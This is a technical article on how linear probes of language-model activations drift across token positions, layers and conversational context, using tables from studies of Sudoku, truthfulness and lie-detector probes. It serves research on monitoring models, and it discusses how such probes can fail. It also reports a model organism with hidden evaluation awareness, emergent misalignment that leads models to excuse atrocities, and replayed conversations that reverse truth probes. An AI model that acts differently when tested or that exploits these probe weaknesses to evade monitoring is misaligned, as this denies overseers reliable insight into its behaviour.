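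Ruscio and colleagues found the reverse for sinks. At the positions that drew the most attention, a classifier choosing among four topics did no better than chance. They used only 64 texts, but Sun and colleagues describe a mechanism consistent with this result. When a token has massive activations, the normalisation before each later step shrinks everything else in its vector, so the normalised vectors of different tokens end up nearly identical. The differences survive in the residual stream, so a probe might detect them in raw activations but not in normalised ones.

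The activation at a full stop may therefore summarise its sentence well, or it may be a nearly constant vector if the full stop has become one of these extreme tokens. This matters because last-token probes are often fitted on such tokens. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the role marker and the end-of-turn marker. Comparing a final full stop with earlier full stops, rather than with a word in mid-sentence, separates a change of position from a change of token type.

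### How much output remains

Some position signals reflect how much text is still to come. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, at every token of a reply, how many tokens remained. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to seven datasets, using only replies that ended on their own.

The probes beat the best constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average error was 37 tokens, against 70 for the constant. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the probe's error was also more than a token lower than that of a countdown from the length estimated at the end of the prompt, so the activations during the reply held information beyond that initial estimate. As a control, probes trained on shuffled targets had errors of about 67 tokens.

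The estimate can also jump. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", where the model starts to reconsider, and fell by 0.7 tokens at comparable positions. The comparison didn't control for which token was present, so the rise may reflect extra work ahead or just a response to the word "Wait" itself.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could predict which tenth of a reasoning trace a token came from, although they did considerably worse on long traces held out from training.

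A signal for remaining length could contaminate a probe for something else. Suppose a deception probe is trained at the 50th token of each reply, and deceptive replies in the training set tend to be longer. Remaining length then helps separate the classes, so the probe's score comes to depend partly on it. If each remaining token adds 0.01 to the score, the score falls by 3.5 between token 50 and the end of a 400-token reply, even if nothing about deception changes.

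Training a probe at the last token doesn't reliably prevent it from picking up a signal for remaining length. Remaining length is zero there in every example, so the signal hardly varies. A covariance-adjusted probe divides by that tiny variance, which can turn a chance difference between the classes into a large weight. Plotting the probe's scores against remaining length, separately for each class, is a simple check for this. The signal doesn't have the same direction in every dataset. Length probes trained on natural-language datasets beat the constant guess on 29 of 44 tests on other datasets, while those trained on synthetic counting tasks did so on 2 of 28.

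### A procedure for measuring drift

A few hundred texts that all reach the furthest position being measured are a reasonable start, with the same texts used at every position. Otherwise the sample at token 500, for example, contains only long texts, and any difference between long and short texts looks like drift. In generated reasoning, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, also found that longer generations mechanically change statistics of the path that activations take, so comparing easy with hard problems is misleading without a correction for length. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) subtracts the average activation in a trace's first segment from the average in its last, then divides the magnitude of the difference by the number of segments to adjust for length.

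The next step is to compute the mean activation μ(y,t), the distribution of norms, and the within-class covariance for each position t and class y. The activations should come from the probe's own layer, after any rescaling the probe applies. Labels of whole texts are enough for this, but "class" then refers to the text, not the token.

Distances between mean activations need a baseline, because noise adds up over thousands of coordinates. If you draw two samples of 200 from the same distribution, with 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, their means will be about 6.4 apart. Along any single direction chosen in advance, the means will typically differ by only 0.1. Dividing the set of texts into two halves and comparing their mean activations at the same position shows how large the noise is.

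A classifier that guesses position gives a broader test. Mix equal numbers of activations from the training and reading positions, train a logistic regression to tell which is which, and test it on texts it hasn't seen. Holding out whole texts is essential, since with more coordinates than examples the classifier can separate its own training set perfectly. Accuracy near 50% means that it found no difference, though one may exist that is nonlinear or too small for the sample. An accuracy of 95% means that the classifier flags 90 percentage points more activations at one position than at the other. In the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues, ½D is then at least 0.9, and the bound is useless. (The same classifier can supply importance weights for retraining.)

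Care is needed to establish what such a classifier has learned. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, an informal write-up of a few hours' work, Nanda gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe used the activation at the end of each word to predict the word's number in the sequence. Among tokens at the same index, its predictions still leaned towards the right word number, so it used more than the index. But Nanda lists two confounds. Index and word number were correlated in the data, and a final token that begins with a space must belong to a one-token word, which gives the probe a clue to the word number. A drift classifier could also rely on token type, so the two positions it compares should have similar kinds of tokens.

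The last step is the one that involves the probe. For each class, project the change in the mean onto w and divide by the spread of scores:

shift of class y at position t = w·(μ(y,t) − μ(y,train)) / √(wᵀΣw)

Here Σ is the covariance within a class at the training position. If both classes shift equally and the spread stays the same, only the threshold needs to change, as with the constant offset in the earlier example. If they shift by different amounts, the gap between them changes. The spread also needs checking, because if the classes stay two units apart while the spread of scores doubles from 1 to 2, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

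Averaging over both classes would be misleading, because the average also shifts when the share of positives changes. If the class means stay at −1 and +1 while the share of positives falls from 50% to 10%, the overall average drops from 0 to −0.8.

### Drift across the probe's direction and along it

The earlier example had two equally common classes with means at −1 and +1. We now add a second coordinate that has the same spread as the first and that the probe, w = (1, 0), ignores. The table compares four reading positions.

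| Change at the reading position | Distance the overall mean moves | Accuracy of a linear position classifier | Frozen probe's AUROC | Frozen probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.92 | 84% |
| Second coordinate rises by 50 | 50 | about 100% | 0.92 | 84% |
| First coordinate rises by 2 | 2 | 74% | 0.92 | 58% |
| Classes swap places | 0 | 50% | 0.08 | 16% |

The drift of 50 is at right angles to w, so every score stays the same. The drift of 2 lies along w and makes the probe label 84% of the negatives as positive. Ranking positions by how far the mean moved, or by how easily a classifier could recognise them, would therefore wrongly suggest that the probe is less reliable at the position with the drift of 50.

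Real drift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to w, and a small deviation can matter if the drift is long. A drift of 50 whose cosine with w is only 0.04 moves the scores by 2, as much as the drift that ruined the threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so even a drift of 50 in a random direction would typically move the scores by about 0.8. The projection of the drift onto w therefore needs to be measured, even when the two are nearly orthogonal.

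Tsatsos saw thresholds fail in this way when the model changed instead of the position. On a second set of prompts, moving the harm probes from base models to distilled ones changed AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.042, but the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts, up from 29–42%.

Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as prompt length, and most turned about as much as the harm direction did. The same comparison would help across token positions. If directions for unrelated properties shift as much as w does, the drift is probably general and is little evidence about the property the probe was meant to detect.

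The bottom row is the earlier case of reversed labels, where the activations keep the same distribution, so no measurement made without labels can detect the failure. A probe can therefore fail without drift, and the second row shows that it can also still work despite drift.

A shift along w can also be correct. Halfway through a restaurant review, the model has read more evidence than it had at the third word. A good sentiment probe should therefore give positive reviews higher scores and negative ones lower scores as the text goes on, which moves the class means apart along w. A remaining-length signal could produce the same pattern if positive reviews were longer. Comparing positive and negative reviews of equal length at the same token can distinguish the two explanations.

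## Testing a frozen probe at other positions and layers

Drift measurements show how far a probe's scores move at a new position. Testing whether the probe still works there requires running it, frozen, on labelled texts and comparing it with a probe refitted at that position. A transfer table shows this comparison for several positions.

### Building a transfer table

This test needs a few positions, such as the 10th token, the 50th and the last, and texts long enough to include all of them. The label should mean the same thing at every position, for example "this review is positive". After splitting the texts into a training set and a test set, you can fit one probe per position on the training texts and run every probe at every position on the test texts. The results form a table with a row for each probe and a column for each reading position, so the diagonal shows how each probe does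 at the position where it was trained. Ten positions take ten fits and a hundred tests, but the model only has to run once on each text.

Each cell needs both AUROC and accuracy at the probe's original threshold, because an offset in the scores lowers accuracy but does not change AUROC. If the probe standardises its inputs, the means and standard deviations must come from the training position, since recomputing them at the reading position would remove much of the offset that accuracy should reveal. Laubrock (2026) recomputed them in *Represented but misread* when moving probes between a base model and its post-trained version, because the aim was to test only the probe's direction.

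In this invented table, each cell gives AUROC and then accuracy:

| Probe trained at | Read at 10th token | Read at 50th token | Read at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th token | 0.62, 59% | 0.60, 57% | 0.61, 57% |
| 50th token | 0.55, 53% | 0.90, 82% | 0.89, 55% |
| last token | 0.54, 52% | 0.70, 64% | 0.95, 88% |

At the 10th token, even the refitted probe reaches only 0.62, so there seems to be little linear signal there. Using more texts, another layer or a nonlinear classifier might still reveal a signal.

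At the 50th token, the last-token probe reaches 0.70 and a probe refitted there reaches 0.90. The activations there contain information about the label, but the best direction is no longer w, the last-token probe's direction. Either the gap between the classes along w has shrunk or the spread along w has grown. The gap and the spread are both easy to compute from the labelled scores.

At the last token, the probe trained at the 50th token has an AUROC of 0.89 but an accuracy of only 55%. It ranks the texts almost as well as at its own position, but an offset has pushed most scores to one side of the threshold, so resetting the threshold would fix it without retraining.

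The table needn't be symmetric. Here the 50th-token probe ranks well at the last token, but the last-token probe ranks poorly at the 50th. That could happen if the last-token probe relied on a feature that the model computes only near the end of a text.

An AUROC well below 0.5 can occur when a persona changes what a direction represents. If a frozen probe clearly outperforms the refitted one, the refitted probe probably had too few training texts, so it is a poor baseline for comparison.

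### Holding out whole texts, and sometimes more

All tokens from a text belong on the same side of the train-test split, as with the drift classifier. Otherwise a probe can score well by using features specific to the texts it was trained on.

Closely related texts should also stay on the same side of the train/test split. Sadeghi and Becker split their truthfulness data by question because each question has about seven answers. Laubrock trained probes to tell human from AI-written German texts, and grouped each human original with all the AI versions derived from it. Shuffling the labels within these groups lowered the probes' average AUROC to 0.50, the chance level, as it should.

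*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter. The researchers trained probes on sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse" to predict whether a given noun was the one acting or the one acted upon. They refitted the probe at each position (the noun and the end of the sentence) instead of testing a frozen one.

At the end of the sentence, probes were 97.5–98.9% accurate in three models when the training and test sentences used the same pair of nouns. Probes trained on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested on a third were only 28.3% accurate, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this reversal to the probing setup because it appeared in every part of the activation they tested. At the noun itself, probes transferred to new pairs, but were only 59–64% accurate.

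Even that modest transfer isn't very convincing. In Qwen3.6-27B, a probe that used only 16 random dimensions of the activation reached 71% on new pairs, while the probe on the full activation reached 59%. The full probe may have overfitted to the two training pairs.

A transfer table built from the easier split would have made the end of the sentence look like an excellent place for a probe. However, Dawlah and colleagues tested transfer only between words. They didn't apply the noun's probe at the end of the sentence, or the end-of-sentence probe at the noun.

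### What the words alone can predict

A high AUROC at a new position may only mean that the wording there reveals the label. A baseline classifier that uses the text but not the activations can test for this. For a transfer table, the baseline should get exactly the tokens up to and including the position where the probe is applied. Otherwise it could use later words, which the probe has no access to.

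Laubrock compared probes with classifiers based on word frequencies. On short chat messages, the median probe had a sensitivity equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.83, while the word-frequency classifier reached about 0.89. On newspaper articles and textbook summaries, the word-frequency classifiers reached at least 0.99. Ordinary differences in vocabulary are therefore enough to explain the probes' success. Such differences may not carry over to other texts. When Laubrock applied probes trained on news to chat messages, those in Gemma 3 models did worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.37.

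A single word in the prompt can predict the label a probe is tested on, so a probe's high AUROC can look like strong evidence unless it is compared with a baseline that uses only that word. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a "§" in its answer when it recognises that it is being tested, then tried to predict the mark from earlier activations. Every prompt from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.973. One of their probes reached 0.931 on BBH just before the model began its reasoning, but only 0.44–0.49 on three other datasets.

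A text-only baseline can also be more powerful than word counts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* compares two sets of linear probes that predict how much a model prefers a task, one on the language models' activations and one on a separate text-embedding model. The probes on the language models did better, which suggests that they used more than a description of the task.

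If the baseline matches the probe, the probe can still be useful as a detector that takes little compute, but its AUROC is then poor evidence that the model represents the property.

### Sudoku probes that kept ranking but stopped classifying

In one study, probes kept a nearly perfect AUROC across a whole sequence while their accuracy fell sharply. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each training text listed the given digits (the clues), then an end-of-clues marker, then the solver's moves, one token per move. The trained model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

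They then fitted 243 linear probes at the end-of-clues marker, using 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing. Each probe predicted whether a particular digit was already present in a particular row, column or box. These probes reached 100% accuracy in the middle layers, while probes for the digit in a single cell peaked at about 80%. So a refitted probe can also score low because its label doesn't match how the model organises information.

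Next, they froze the 243 probes and applied them at every later token of the solution. Exact-match accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if every yes-or-no answer in a group is right, fell steadily towards zero as the grid filled up. Over the same tokens, AUROC stayed at about 1.0 for the probes in layers 4 to 7 and dipped only to about 0.98 for those in layer 8.

Exact match is a harsh measure. If a group has nine answers and each is independently right 75% of the time, exact match is only 8%. Still, a fall from 100% to nearly zero means that many individual answers were wrong, even though the probes still ranked the boards almost perfectly.

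Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the fall to a change in the base rate. As the grid fills, almost every digit becomes present in almost every row, column and box, so the best threshold changes. The probes still use the threshold they learned on much emptier grids.

The base rate changes a lot as the grid fills. In a correctly part-filled grid, the digit that belongs in each empty cell is missing from that cell's row, column and box. With k empty cells, 3k of the 243 answers are therefore "absent", and the share of "present" answers is 1 − k/81. This share rises from 33% for a puzzle with 27 clues to 89% when nine cells remain empty.

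But a change in the base rate (prior shift) can't explain the fall by itself. It leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, so a threshold that separated the two classes perfectly at the end of the clues would still do so later. The scores must therefore have moved relative to the threshold.

An example with invented scores shows the difference. Each class has a spread of 1, and the threshold is 0:

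| Stage | Share "present" | Mean score, absent | Mean score, present | AUROC | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of clues | 33% | −6 | +6 | 1.00 | 100% | about 0 |
| Later, only the share changes | 89% | −6 | +6 | 1.00 | 100% | about 0 |
| Later, all scores also fall by 10 | 89% | −16 | −4 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.84 |

The last column is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 for "present", 0 for "absent"). Kniazev and Fijalkow report that this error rose sharply along the solution and approached the maximum of 1.0 for the layer-8 probes. A probe that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. An error near 1 means that the probes assigned high probability to the wrong label almost everywhere. Since nearly every correct answer at that stage is "present", their scores must have fallen far below the threshold.

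The two explanations call for different repairs. If only the base rate had changed, adding the change in log prior odds to b would correct the probabilities. In the example this change is 2.8, but the scores have fallen by 10, so adding 2.8 would still leave about 89% of the "present" cases below the threshold. The size of such a drop has to be measured from scores at the new position.

The cause of the shift in scores is unclear. The end-of-clues marker is a special token that appears once per puzzle, while all later readings come from other kinds of token, mostly moves. This difference may account for part of the offset, but it would more likely cause a sudden drop than a steady decline. A signal in the activations that tracks how full the grid is would fit the steady decline better. Plotting each class's scores against the number of empty cells would be a good way to check this.

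Kniazev and Fijalkow's main conclusion holds despite this objection. An AUROC of about 1.0 means that the old directions still separate the classes, so a refitted probe could hardly rank the boards any better. The evidence is weaker when only one empty cell is left, because only 1 in 81 answers is then "absent", which gives each probe about 16 negative examples among the 1,280 test puzzles.

### One direction scored at every token

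Sadeghi and Becker's last-token directions, which lost AUROC when scored at every token, are a less favourable case for frozen probes. Besides taking the maximum score, the team tried mean pooling, which averages the activations of a text and fits a new direction to the averages. The AUROCs on held-out texts were:

| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum over tokens, frozen direction | Mean activation, refitted direction |
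|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

The maximum was significantly worse than the last token in all six cases, after correction for multiple comparisons. Mean pooling was significantly worse in two cases, both for truthfulness, and its small gains for sentiment were not significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because a review expresses its sentiment throughout, not just at the end.

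The maximum column and the Sudoku experiment test different uses of a score, so they don't prove that last-token directions fail at other tokens while the Sudoku directions succeed. Kniazev and Fijalkow ranked boards at the same stage of the solution, where an offset shared by all boards doesn't change the ranking. Taking the maximum compares tokens within a text, so an offset at some tokens can determine which token scores highest. Suppose a direction gives every comma a score of 5, and gives the last token +1 in positive texts and −1 in negative ones. The last token's score ranks the texts perfectly, but every text with a comma has a maximum of 5.

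The drop could therefore come from directions that fit other tokens badly, from offsets between tokens, or from taking the maximum. Sadeghi and Becker didn't fit a direction to individual tokens from all positions, which would have helped separate these causes. They tried the maximum with directions computed from averaged activations, and these never beat the last token either. This is only weak evidence that the maximum itself is part of the problem, because the average activation of a text can differ a lot from the activation of any one token in it.

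A transfer table would be more informative here. If the last-token direction had a high AUROC at each earlier position separately, the problem would come from offsets or from taking the maximum. If its AUROC were low at positions where a refitted probe's was high, the problem would come from the direction.

### Signals that fade, and probes that miss them

When a frozen probe's AUROC falls at later positions in a text, the information may be fading, or it may be encoded along a different direction from the one the probe uses. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the test for each explanation.

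They gave a model nine numbered sentences and added a random vector to the activations of one of them. A linear probe then had to identify that sentence from a later token, with a one-in-nine (11%) chance of guessing right. In networks with random, untrained weights, and with an added vector eight times as long as a typical activation, accuracy fell with distance from the end of the list:

| Further tokens after the list | Accuracy of refitted probe |
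|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5% |
| 16 | 29.8% |
| 64 | 23.5% |
| 256 | 21.5% |

Rubin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each distance, so the decline can't come from applying a direction learned at one distance to another. A linear probe trained on 360 examples recovered less information at 256 tokens than at 0.

In another test, Rubin and colleagues froze the probes. Accuracy was 21–29% on new numbered sentences but dropped to 11–12%, about chance, when they removed the numbering. They point out that this drop doesn't show that the information had disappeared, because they didn't refit a probe on the unnumbered text. Removing the numbering also shortened the text and moved the remaining tokens, so the test changed format and position together.

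Some labels are hard to predict early on because the relevant events haven't happened yet. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would solve a school mathematics problem correctly. Classifiers using activations from the first two steps of the reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.61 across layers, compared with 0.81 for those using the activation just before the final answer. Each classifier was trained and tested at the same stage, so a probe trained at the end of the reasoning probably wouldn't do much better than 0.61 at the start.

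Donnelly and colleagues froze every probe, which makes their results harder to interpret. They fitted ten probes on the original Qwen3.5-27B so that none could learn the meaning of the "§". Four were trained on the last token of prompts that announced either an evaluation or a real conversation. The other six were trained on the token before a sentence in which the model remarked on being tested. They then applied all ten to the fine-tuned model at 11 positions, from the start of the user's message to 16 tokens into the answer.

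The table shows results for the probe that did best just before the reasoning. For comparison, the team also tested 12 neutral directions. The last column gives their 95th percentile, which only about one neutral direction in twenty should exceed. All figures are medians over four datasets.

| Position | AUROC of the probe | 95th percentile of neutral directions |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the reasoning | 0.661 | 0.692 |
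| Start of the reasoning | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| 25% through | 0.516 | 0.551 |
| 50% through | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| 75% through | 0.491 | 0.549 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.575 | 0.561 |

The probe's median AUROC of 0.661 just before the reasoning is weak evidence of a signal that fades once the reasoning starts, because some neutral directions score higher at the same position. Across all ten probes and 11 positions, only 8 of the 110 AUROCs exceed the neutral 95th percentile, and we would expect 5 or 6 to do so by chance. That percentile is a rough estimate because there are only 12 neutral directions. The 0.661 median also combines very different results across datasets. Just before the reasoning, the same probe reached 0.794 on real user conversations and 0.850 on BBH, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on the other two.

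The low scores during the reasoning don't show that the model had stopped representing the evaluation. These probes came from a different model and mostly from different positions, and the team didn't refit a probe to see how well a linear probe could have done. The team also chose the best layer separately for each position, using labels from the original model. One probe used layer 14 just before the reasoning and layer 36 a quarter of the way through, so the scores in its row can differ in layer as well as position. The team rightly chose layers for the neutral directions in the same way, because otherwise a probe could look better than its controls just by having more layers to select from.

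### Moving a probe between layers

The same kind of table works for layers, with training layers as rows and reading layers as columns. There is more reason to expect transfer between layers than between positions, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. At any one token,

w·h(later layer) = w·h(training layer) + w·(everything added in between)

At a given token, a later layer's activation is the earlier layer's activation plus whatever the layers in between add. If they add little along the probe direction w, the probe's scores barely change. If they add the same amount along w to every example, all the scores shift equally and AUROC stays the same. The ranking can get worse only if the amount added along w differs between examples. No such sum relates the activations of two tokens in the same layer, which are separate vectors linked only through attention.

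In the Sudoku model, probes trained at layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while probes trained at layers 4 to 7 had near-perfect exact match throughout that range. Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model's representation of rows, columns and boxes first appears at layer 4 and stays stable through layer 7.

The stability between layers 4 and 7 is well supported, since even a moderate offset would have lowered exact match. The failure of the early probes is harder to interpret. Along the solution, exact match collapsed while AUROC stayed near 1.0, so ruling out another offset here would require an AUROC table for the layers. However, refitted probes only became near-perfect at layer 4, which suggests that the representation was at least incomplete before then.

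*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a more gradual change in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. The correlation between refitted probes' predictions and the model's measured preferences was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and rose to 0.835 at layer 29. But the probes' weight vectors formed one loose group in layers 2 to 17 and another, nearly orthogonal to the first, in layers 29 to 59. From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained at one layer predicted preferences well at the others in that range, but transfer between the early and late halves of the model was poor. Someone who tested only a late probe at layer 2 might wrongly conclude that the early layers contain no information about preferences.

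The study measured correlation, which ignores any constant added to the scores, so the result supports reusing a direction between late layers but not reusing a threshold. The study also fitted separate probes at two tokens near the end of the prompt, and their best correlations were almost the same, at 0.835 and 0.825. This shows that both tokens contain the information, but not that a probe trained at one would work at the other.

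Similarity between vectors is an unreliable substitute for testing the frozen probe. Within the late group, some pairs of weight vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, yet the probes transferred well. Sun, Dong and colleagues found something similar in their study of reasoning. They trained probes to recognise which step of a solution the model had reached, using answers with explicit "Step 1", "Step 2" markers, and then applied them to free-form answers. The two sets of activations had an average cosine similarity of just 0.41, but the frozen probes were 83–93% accurate at their best layers, compared with about 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

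Refitted probes alone can make layers look more interchangeable than they are. Sadeghi and Becker refitted their directions at ten depths in three models. From three-eighths of the way through the network onwards, AUROC for each concept varied by at most 0.04. This is useful to anyone who can train a probe at the layer they want to use, but refitting doesn't test whether a probe trained at one of these layers works at another.

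Researchers have faced the same problem when reading a model's predictions from its middle layers. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the model's final readout to earlier layers without changing it, much like a frozen probe. The tuned lens, from 2023, first uses a learned affine map to translate each layer's activations into the coordinates of the final layer, as Dawlah and colleagues describe it. An affine map multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a vector c. For a linear probe, this amounts to new weights and a new offset:

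w·(Ah + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

A map of this kind can correct both a rotated direction and a shifted score, and fitting it doesn't require labels for the property that the probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker used the same idea to move probes between models. They fitted the maps on Wikipedia sentences, with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment, and the translated probes kept 81–91% of the AUROC above 0.5 that the target model's own probes achieved. One could fit a similar map between two token positions, but both activations would have to come from the same sentence, and the earlier one can't contain information from later words.

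## When context reverses what a direction stands for

A frozen probe can rank examples backwards, even at the layer and kind of token it was trained on, if the preceding conversation changes what its direction stands for. The opposite-day experiment of Lampinen and colleagues was an extreme case of this conditional shift. Their other experiments matter more for monitoring, because replayed conversations reversed the probe's scores on one topic but left its scores on general facts roughly unchanged.

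### Measuring factuality at the answer token

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The team wrote yes/no questions, half with "Yes" as the true answer. They added each question to a conversation twice, once with each answer, and took the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. This gave scores for the true and false answers in the same context, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. The training questions covered general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and at first had no conversation before them.

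A margin summarises the results:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A negative margin means that false answers score higher than true ones on average. A shifted threshold can't cause this, because the probe's bias b and any offset that the context adds to both answers cancel in each difference. A few questions with very large differences could dominate the sum, so it also helps to count the questions with a positive difference.

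The true and false answers moved much closer together after an announcement of opposite day with no examples, and changed places after two examples of reversed answers. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Both kinds of probe reversed in Qwen3 14B as well, though with more noise.

The model's own answers also changed, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. This suggests that the probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give, which matched the true answer throughout training. A probe that tracked the model's own answers perfectly would look 99% accurate as a truth probe at the start and 12% accurate on opposite day.

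Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set. The expected answer is true in one half of this set and false in the other, so a probe that relies only on which answer is expected can't fit both halves. The new probe ranked general facts correctly with or without the opposite-day prompt.

### Conversations that reversed one topic

The team then replayed two scripts as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

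In both conversations, the retrained probe's margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while its margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakras script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
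| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The general questions are a useful control for position. They came after the same number of tokens in the same conversations, so distance from the start can't explain why only the on-topic answers reversed. Their stability may be slightly exaggerated, because the team chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions in these conversations. But the ordering of the results was the same in every layer where the probe worked at all, starting about a third of the way through the network.

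The chakras result is also easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the chakras script contains plainly false claims. Scoring the consciousness questions depends on whether a language model has experiences, which is disputed.

Probes trained with and without opposite-day examples showed similar reversals in both conversations. The examples had removed the probe's dependence on one instruction, but a long conversation can change the expected answer without containing an instruction to lie.

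The reversal also appeared when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation instead of being given a script. It was much weaker after science-fiction stories that a user had asked for, even though the model's own turn contained the story. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and one about a language model becoming conscious had somewhat more. The 12B version of Gemma showed weaker reversals, and the 4B version showed little change. The 4B model may be worse at using the conversation, so this isn't clear evidence that larger models have less stable representations.

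The reversal can also affect attempts to steer a model. In a separate experiment, the team found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when they added it to the activations. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction pushed answers to chakras questions towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, it kept its original effect, so a reversal in a probe's scores doesn't mean that steering will reverse too.

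### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Gemma's scores on consciousness questions swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A lasting change in what the model represents as true wouldn't reverse with each message.

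This explanation fits the weak effect of stories, since an author can write about a conscious machine without claiming to be one. It also fits the result of a test in which the user ended the chakras conversation by asking for a review and the model's scripted reply criticised its earlier claims. This exchange reversed much of the drop in the on-topic margin, but didn't bring it above zero. It also lowered the margin for general facts, which the team hadn't expected, though Gemma's accuracy on those facts stayed at 94.8%.

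Alternatively, the conversation may have changed the model's beliefs, depending partly on what counts as a belief shift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines it as any change in a model's stated beliefs or behaviour after it has read more context. That definition includes a fall from 77.8% to 0% on chakras questions, but it would also include an actor reciting lines.

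Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a more demanding test. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and studied claims the figure would have accepted but that are false today. Besides reading truth probes, they challenged the model on each claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and checked whether it used the claim in later reasoning. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly much more widely after training on narrow harmful data (here bad medical advice).

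| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defends them when challenged | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in a historical character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The truth score is scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. For the misaligned model, the rise in truth score given here is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, the type of claim with the largest rise. Role-play changed what the model asserted but barely changed the probe's scores or the model's commitment to the claims. Prompting the model to play a character, without any training, also left the scores of false claims far from those of true ones.

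The experiments differ in several ways, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the full reversals in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored a statement at the end of the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's answer after it had already taken a position over several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues' results didn't change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's own turn, so the earlier turns may be the more important difference, although neither team tested this directly. Challenging Gemma after the chakras conversation, and checking whether it reasons from the false claims, would help show how extensive the change is.

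### Did the probe ever measure truth?

A reversal may also mean that the probe was tracking something other than truth from the start. In its training data, a true answer is usually also a likely one that follows the instructions and fits the speaker, so the probe's training accuracy can't show which of these properties it relies on.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated some of these properties. They collected answers from three models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, along with true answers from the same models acting as a normal assistant. If each answer keeps its own system prompt (the instructions that set up the conversation), a probe can succeed just by recognising the prompt. So they also placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. In a further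 test of compliance, the right answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it.

These are the AUROCs for four of the linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, where a high value means that true answers score higher:

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
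| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

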